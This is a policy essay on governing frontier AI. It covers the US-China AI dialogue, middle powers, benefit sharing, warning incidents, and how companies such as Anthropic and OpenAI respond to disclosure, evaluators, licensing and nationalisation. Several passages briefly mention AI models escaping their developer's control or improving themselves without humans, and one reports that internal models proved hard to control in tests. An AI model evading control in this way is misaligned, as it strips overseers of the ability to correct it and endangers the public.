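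China presents itself as a supporter of global rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. It was meant to coordinate rules and help developing countries share in the technology, not to inspect laboratories. President Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. That September, a foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China therefore seems to see its own organisation as an addition to the UN's work.

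China has given up little for this support so far. Chatham House thinks Beijing can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Washington therefore objects to the central authority itself, while Beijing objects to being inspected. Sealed systems that check a data centre's records without revealing its secrets could ease the Chinese objection, but they are unfinished, and both sides would still have to be persuaded to trust them.

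The UN bodies have limited roles. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence about AI's risks and benefits, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with civilian AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel could help governments agree on how dangerous AI is, which is one of the conditions for consent, but it can't inspect a data centre or stop a training run. Chatham House warns that the UN's search for consensus can reduce agreements to whatever the least willing member will accept.

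### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The United States and China have made more progress by talking directly. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. The United States had proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents that threaten national security.

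Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. He and Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next session by November, and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the name doesn't mean that the two governments are negotiating about superintelligence. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses the term "AI".

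*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

Much about the incident channel is still undecided. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents are serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November...* (2026) found that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

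Bessent had expected the November talks to cover methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether a separate session took place. No such session or agreed testing method was publicly reported.

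Bessent reported the most specific result the next day. He told the broadcaster CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports Xi's view that AI should always remain under human control, but doesn't mention an agreement about military decisions. China may have chosen not to publicise the agreement.

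In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover much more, but neither government has published a definition of a "major" action or a way to check compliance. Checking would be difficult because a human officer who has ten seconds to approve an AI's recommendation is involved in the decision but may have little influence on it.

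These agreements could still reduce the risk of accidental war. If an American AI system broke into a Chinese network by accident, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But the agreements do nothing about the commitment problem, because neither side has accepted a limit on how powerful its AI can become. In the CNBC interview, Bessent also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

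The dialogue also depends on the rest of the US-China relationship. It began as part of trade negotiations, and in September Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by only two months. A new dispute over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks too. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Countries between the two leaders

Middle powers such as France, Britain and Japan are wealthy and influential but don't lead in frontier AI. A deal between Washington and Beijing could make them safer without giving them any say in it. Chatham House finds that fear of losing access to the technology has made them less willing to regulate it strictly. Some have chosen to work more closely with the United States through "Pax Silica", an American-led group that cooperates on secure supply chains.

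*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) concludes that, on its present course, the European Union may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic decline. Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and its companies' models are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The paper recommends that the President of the European Commission order a report on how to prepare for AGI, including how Europe could strengthen international stability.

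Europe has some leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But ASML relies on American parts, and a European government that withheld the machines would be confronting the United States, which it depends on for its defence. Negele and colleagues judge that Europe's main strategic levers give it limited influence.

Multi-sovereign deterrence would give such countries a direct share of control. It extends MAIM, the proposed regime of threatened sabotage, beyond the two leaders. An international organisation would hold most frontier compute at a few secure sites, and each member state would have the means to monitor and halt dangerous projects. If one government tried to take over the organisation, the others could stop it. European countries could start by forming a coalition open to all and announcing what kind of AI development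 would lead them to intervene.

This would ease the fear of later domination, which a deal between two countries leaves unresolved for everyone else. But it would also make a mistaken intervention more likely. If each state with the power to intervene had a 1% yearly chance of doing so wrongly, the yearly chance of at least one mistaken intervention would be about 2% with two states and 18% with twenty. Requiring several members to agree before anyone acts would reduce false alarms but slow the response to a real breakout.

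Europe would probably also struggle to make the threat believable before such an organisation existed. France and Britain have nuclear weapons and capable intelligence services, but they would be threatening to sabotage companies in an allied country that supplies much of their own AI. A less ambitious role seems more realistic for now. Middle powers could host inspectors, test verification equipment on their own data centres, and offer neutral experts to settle disputes between the two leaders. This would give them a place in a future agreement without their having to threaten anyone.

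### Sharing the benefits

Benefit sharing means giving countries that accept limits on AI a share of what AI produces. It raises the value of joining for countries that would otherwise lose little by staying out. In the earlier example, a follower that fears domination values joining at 34. If it sees a 10% chance of catastrophe, it values refusing at 36. It would join if it received extra benefits worth a little more than 2.5 points for as long as the agreement held.

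If the leader provides these benefits, its own share falls, and it should join only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above 30%, instead of 27%. That may be acceptable. A larger problem is that some of the benefits would also help the recipient build a rival system.

| What members receive | Why it could persuade them | What they could do after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| A share of AI revenue | They can spend it on anything | Buy chips, if anyone will sell to them |
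| AI through a remote service | Better medicine, research and public services | Very little, since the supplier can end access |
| Data centres on their territory | Jobs and some physical control | Seize the chips |
| Model weights | Independence from the supplier | Run and modify the model indefinitely |

Technology supplied for peaceful use can also help a country make a nuclear explosive. Canada gave India a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water to run it, on the understanding that India would use them for peaceful purposes. India used the reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974, which it described as peaceful. The ozone fund avoided this problem because the substitutes it paid for could not damage the ozone layer as much as the chemicals they replaced.

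If sharing made cheating easier and lowered the agreement's chance of holding from 80% to 70%, the follower in the example would need more than twice as much in benefits to join. If the leader provided those benefits, it would join only if it put the chance of catastrophe above 38%. An offer generous enough to win over the follower could therefore make the leader refuse.

Remote AI services and money look like the best things to offer most countries, because they are valuable but easy to withdraw. Being easy to withdraw also makes them less reassuring, since a country that depends on a foreign service for its hospitals and tax offices has to trust the supplier. Having several suppliers, or contracts that no single government can cancel, would help. China already has capable AI, so cheap access to American models would give it little reason to sign. It would care more about an end to chip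 controls and a secure position in the final arrangement, which are much harder for Washington to give.

### Whether a warning incident would help

Chatham House thinks durable governance of AI may have to wait for a crisis. A serious incident could change a leader's mind about the danger, but only if it were strong evidence. If the leader in the example starts with a 10% estimate of catastrophe and needs to pass 27%, the incident has to be more than three times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't.

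The same incident could also make winning look more valuable. An AI system that shut down a country's banks would be frightening, but it would also show generals what such a system could do to an enemy. If the leading state expected 75 points from the race instead of 60, it would accept central control only if it put the chance of catastrophe above 41%. To persuade it, the incident would then have to be more than six times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that was not.

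The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led to both arms control and an arms buildup. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But a senior Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, told an American official that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again, and the Soviet Union built up its missile force over the following decade.

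The ozone hole was a more helpful warning. British scientists reported it in 1985, and in 1990 governments turned the Montreal Protocol's planned 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out. Nobody could blame the hole on a rival's attack, and governments already had a treaty to strengthen.

An AI incident would probably help most if it were clearly an accident, harmed the country whose company caused it, and left evidence that experts on both sides could examine. A cyberattack by unknown people using a Chinese model would be more likely to intensify the rivalry, and Bessent's remarks suggest how Washington would interpret it. Governments can't choose which kind happens first, but they could draft emergency terms beforehand, such as a 90-day halt to the largest training runs while both sides investigate.

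The incident channel could supply the shared facts if governments use it. A government that reports an accident in one of its laboratories gives its rival an argument for sanctions or even sabotage, so it may prefer to stay silent. American aviation offers a partial solution. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, and they have filed a very large number of reports. Washington and Beijing could likewise promise not to punish each other for accidents reported within a few days, and treat concealment as a serious violation.

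## When companies accept or resist central control

Most frontier AI laboratories belong to private companies, which would have to carry out much of any agreement between Washington and Beijing. A company can judge central control as a state does, by comparing it with what would happen otherwise, which is often a stricter rule a year or two later.

### What a company gains and loses

A company may support a rule that it wouldn't follow voluntarily, because the rule also restrains its rivals. Suppose that holding a model back for more testing costs a company 10 in delayed sales, and another 30 if competitors use the delay to take its customers. The testing is worth 20 to the company because it makes a ruinous accident less likely. The company won't test alone, because that would cost it 40, but it would welcome a law that makes everyone test, because then testing would cost it only 10. So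 a company that asks for rules it doesn't already follow isn't necessarily being hypocritical. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues along these lines. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his warning that one company's defection is enough to endanger the public.

A single federal law can also be easier to follow than a different law in every state. If someone sues after an accident, a company that followed an official procedure has a better defence, and some laws limit damages.

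Rules can also keep competitors out. A compliance programme that costs $20 million a year would use 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in sales, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up with $100 million. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller companies that aren't at the frontier. That would protect most start-ups, but a newcomer would still face the full cost once it began to compete with Anthropic.

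But a company can also lose profit, secrecy and control over its models. The profits at stake are very large. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a value above $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The table lists the main measures roughly in order of how much a company would lose under each.

| Measure | What the company gives up | American example |
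|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Some secrecy | California's law SB 53 |
| Outside evaluators | Secrecy about unreleased models and safety practices | Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Licensing | The final say over training and release | Amodei's proposal that the government could block models |
| Government shares | Part of its profits, and perhaps some votes | OpenAI's reported offer of 5% |
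| Directed production | Its choice of customers and uses | The Defense Department's threat to compel Anthropic |
| Nationalisation | Ownership | Calls to seize the AI companies |
| Prohibition | The product itself | A bill to ban superintelligence |

The order isn't strict. A small government shareholding without votes would interfere less than a licence that officials could refuse.

### From disclosure to a federal bill

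Anthropic has accepted disclosure more readily than tighter control. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of many AI models that cost more than $100 million to develop. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that Anthropic came to favor the bill after helping to change it, but said only that its benefits "likely" outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

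A year later Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, which makes the biggest developers publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. The law took effect in January 2026. Anthropic already published a safety policy, so the law added fairly little to what it had to do and made its rivals do something similar. Anthropic (2025) said in its endorsement it would still prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones.

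In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft's main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court.

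The draft would also preempt, or override, some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. A company has more to gain from preemption when it expects stricter state laws, and Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that stronger state laws were imminent.

Hashim compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that these evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the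 draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

The draft would give the Commerce Department a formal way to stop a dangerous model, but it would also keep state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risks. Calvin therefore thinks it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so any tightening of the rules would need another act of Congress. This is probably the draft's worst fault, because the field changes every few months. Hashim does think the draft handles company security, escaped models and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act.

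Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In a statement, he described the text as a translation of proposals Anthropic had advocated for months, and said it left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the statement at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and replies that a draft like this still shows Congress what the company would accept. In December, Amodei said he hadn't read the text and that his staff had gone beyond their task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

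### Letting evaluators in

September's White House Accord calls for outside evaluators but doesn't require anyone to admit them. Anthropic and OpenAI have since made their own arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes access for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organisations.

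| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Six METR staff, with other evaluators getting less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | Roughly what an employee can | Whatever falls within an agreed scope |
| Company's power over reports | Can't veto METR's reports, but can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

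Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative when METR first reported from inside the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up.

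Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold details about compute and training, since they would help competitors and thieves. But outsiders can't check the estimate without the evidence behind it. A government that planned to base a speed limit on such reports would need officials who could read them in full.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is still too close to the company, partly because it shares a building with staff from AI laboratories. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job. The more serious objection is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors.

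Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation over five years, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. There is also no settled way to fund them. Under the leaked draft, companies could pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, but an evaluator could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

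There is good evidence that auditors report more honestly when they are independent of the companies they audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly 500 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. A similar system for AI would be easy to write into law, although few organisations can yet evaluate a frontier model.

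### Licences and speed limits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposed going further than the leaked draft. He wants mandatory testing, with the government able to block dangerous models from release and internal use. He would also limit how quickly developers may use a much more capable model to help build the next one, and how fast the whole industry advances. The aim is to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.

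Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day waiting period. Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This fits the example of the testing law, since the company accepts the shorter wait alone and asks for a law that would impose the longer one on everyone. If a developer produces a much better model every 120 days and the wait adds to that time, 14 days would slow its progress by about 10%, and 90 days by about 43%. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could continue doing research during the wait.

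An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei proposes combining domestic limits with stricter export controls, blocks on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection against theft. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks this won't buy enough time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making superintelligence safe will probably take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research soon and negotiate with China. Amodei, though he asks for rules more loudly than any other company leader, would oppose the kind of halt that Scher and colleagues drafted. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get there first.

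Congress may take up these ideas in January, when Democrats gain control of both houses. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that he expects President Trump's administration to veto any regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

### Shares, seizure and bans

Politicians from both parties have proposed that the public own part of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to hold half of each large AI company. Trump said in June that the companies could give the government stakes for the benefit of the public. OpenAI then reportedly offered a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) suggests that companies would be paying Trump to leave them alone. If so, a company might give up shares even if it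 gained nothing from public ownership itself.

Spencer Ackerman, a left-wing journalist, goes much further in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). He wants the state to seize the companies without paying their owners, because he thinks a handful of rich men control a weapon of mass destruction. He would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put government orders ahead of others. That law doesn't clearly allow the president to take over a company, and the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from running the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Outright seizure would therefore almost certainly need an act of Congress and a great deal of money.

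Adam Thierer argues against every form of state ownership in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation, and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation. He argues that both let officials decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support, when competition would discover better ones. He also sees both as a threat to free speech, and prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

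His objection to government shares is persuasive, because owning shares would give the government a reason to regulate leniently. If blocking an unsafe model cut a company's value by $100 billion, a government with 5% of the shares would lose $5 billion, and one with 50% would lose $50 billion. His argument from competition is weaker when the danger is that companies racing each other will skimp on safety. General regulation could also address that danger, but only if it were strict enough to slow at least one company down.

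A government can also try to control how companies' models are used without taking ownership. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on access for every lawful use and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act or label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. When Anthropic still refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Defense Department applied the label. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department, which OpenAI said kept similar limits.

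Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling was final. Amodei signed the White House Accord in September despite the dispute, though Basu still described him that autumn as a "MAGA bogeyman".

Anthropic's position is consistent, since a company can want the government to stop dangerous models and still refuse to let it decide how safe ones are used. But a company that stresses how powerful its product is makes officials more eager to control it. In a June essay, Amodei wrote that AI models had become tools of national strategic consequence.

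A ban would leave companies with the least freedom. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), an article in the magazine Reason, states the main objection in its title. The bill hasn't become law, and in November Casar made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement his priority for the next Congress.

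That narrower ban is much closer to what Amodei proposes, so at least one large company is more likely to support it. Its effect would depend on how it defined self-improving AI. If it covered only AI that improves itself with no human involvement, a developer could comply by having one engineer approve the work of thousands of AI agents.

### How companies resist

Lobbying is the cheapest form of resistance, but companies don't all lobby for the same thing. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political fund, Leading the Future, which started with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Companies can also sue, as Anthropic did, and a lawsuit may delay a rule for years even if the company loses.

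Moving abroad is harder for frontier AI developers than for most software companies, because frontier developers depend on huge data centres and on chips that need export licences. A company that moves can also remain under pressure from the country it left. The AI company Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed in December to sell itself to the American company Meta. Within weeks, Chinese officials announced that they would review the deal. A law that applied to everyone who sells AI to Americans would also be hard to escape by moving.

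A developer could instead publish its model's weights. No regulator can recall them once other people have copies, so even the threat to publish gives a company some bargaining power. Carrying out that threat would be expensive for Anthropic or OpenAI, which earn their money by selling access to their models. Companies that are behind, or that profit mainly from chips or advertising, have much less to lose. A licensing law would therefore have to apply before anyone published a model, and preferably before training began.

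### What employees can do

Skilled researchers are hard to replace, which gives them influence that shareholders and regulators often lack. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on military drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. But staff don't always push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

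Dissent grew in 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as Ackerman recounts. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher who stayed at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade.

In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Axios said both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it too might slow down or hold models back.

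Some employees have discussed keeping future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that this wouldn't make the models safe, which seems right, because a company could still use an internal model to build a stronger one. Rules that apply only when a model goes on sale would encourage companies to keep models internal. Amodei's proposals also cover internal use, where employees would be among the few people able to report a violation.

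Employees' influence is limited. Many own shares whose value depends on continued progress, and Anthropic's shares are now publicly traded. Resigning in protest can also leave the company with a less cautious staff. Employees would probably have more effect if the law protected those who reported dangers to the government while staying in their jobs. They would then be more useful to a regulator than evaluators who saw only what the company agreed to show.

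### Safety or advantage

A company's public support for regulation is weak evidence of its motives. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to care mainly about safety or mainly about commercial advantage. If 90% of safety-focused companies and 70% of commercially focused ones would publicly support regulation, such support raises the observer's estimate that the company cares mainly about safety from 50% to only 56%. If 60% of safety-focused companies but only 20% of commercially focused ones would delay a profitable training run, a delay raises the estimate from 50% to 75%.

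Anthropic did delay its next training run from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment. It said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay is better evidence than an essay, as long as it was costly. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the day it announced the delay and the 14-day wait. Investors evidently didn't expect the measures to do serious damage, though other news may also have moved the price.

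Anthropic's confidential draft was weaker than the proposals its chief executive made publicly six weeks later, in ways that protect the company, such as letting evaluators certify themselves. Hashim interprets this as business interests winning out over safety. He quotes Mowshowitz, who suggests that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it fears the government being unable to enforce rules on everyone. This fear is understandable given how the Defense Department treated the company. It would explain the demand for a court hearing better than a simple wish for profit would, but it doesn't explain why evaluators should need no licence.

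Another test is whether a company keeps its promises when a competitor is catching up. Anthropic loosened a central safety pledge as competition grew. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety". But the change is also what one would expect from a company that cares about safety and would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

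The evidence so far suggests that companies have mixed motives. A company indifferent to safety would have little reason to ask for limits on its own internal research, which may produce its biggest gains. But commercial interest and fear of the government appear to have shaped the details of what companies propose. Lawmakers could learn more about these motives by requiring companies to publish the legislative text they circulate, and by offering them a rule that would restrict the leading company more than its rivals. If Anthropic supported a 90-day wait that applied to it earlier than to companies with weaker models, commercial advantage would be a much less convincing explanation for its support.

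### How foreign governments might see it

Some forms of control would alarm China more than others, whatever Washington intended. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed fund bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and gained a board seat, and American politicians cited this as evidence that Beijing controlled the company behind TikTok. If the US government took a 5% stake in OpenAI, Chinese officials could likewise conclude that Washington controlled the company. Even if the shares carried no votes, Beijing might see them as a step towards the kind of national project that gives a rival reasons to attack.

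Forcing companies to drop their limits on military use could alarm foreign governments even more. A company that refuses to supply fully autonomous weapons gives those governments a little reassurance that one source of American power has limits, though another company may supply the weapons instead. That reassurance is lost if the Defense Department can remove the limits by threatening the company. Nationalisation would remove them completely, and rivals would have to assume that the American military could use every frontier model. This risk would add to the dangers inside a single project.

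Licensing should worry Chinese leaders less, because it shows that the US government can stop its own companies, which any treaty would require. If Washington also wanted the public to share in the profits, it could tax the companies, or put non-voting shares in a fund that pays dividends to citizens and has no access to the models. Beijing might still suspect a hidden purpose, but it would have less evidence for one.
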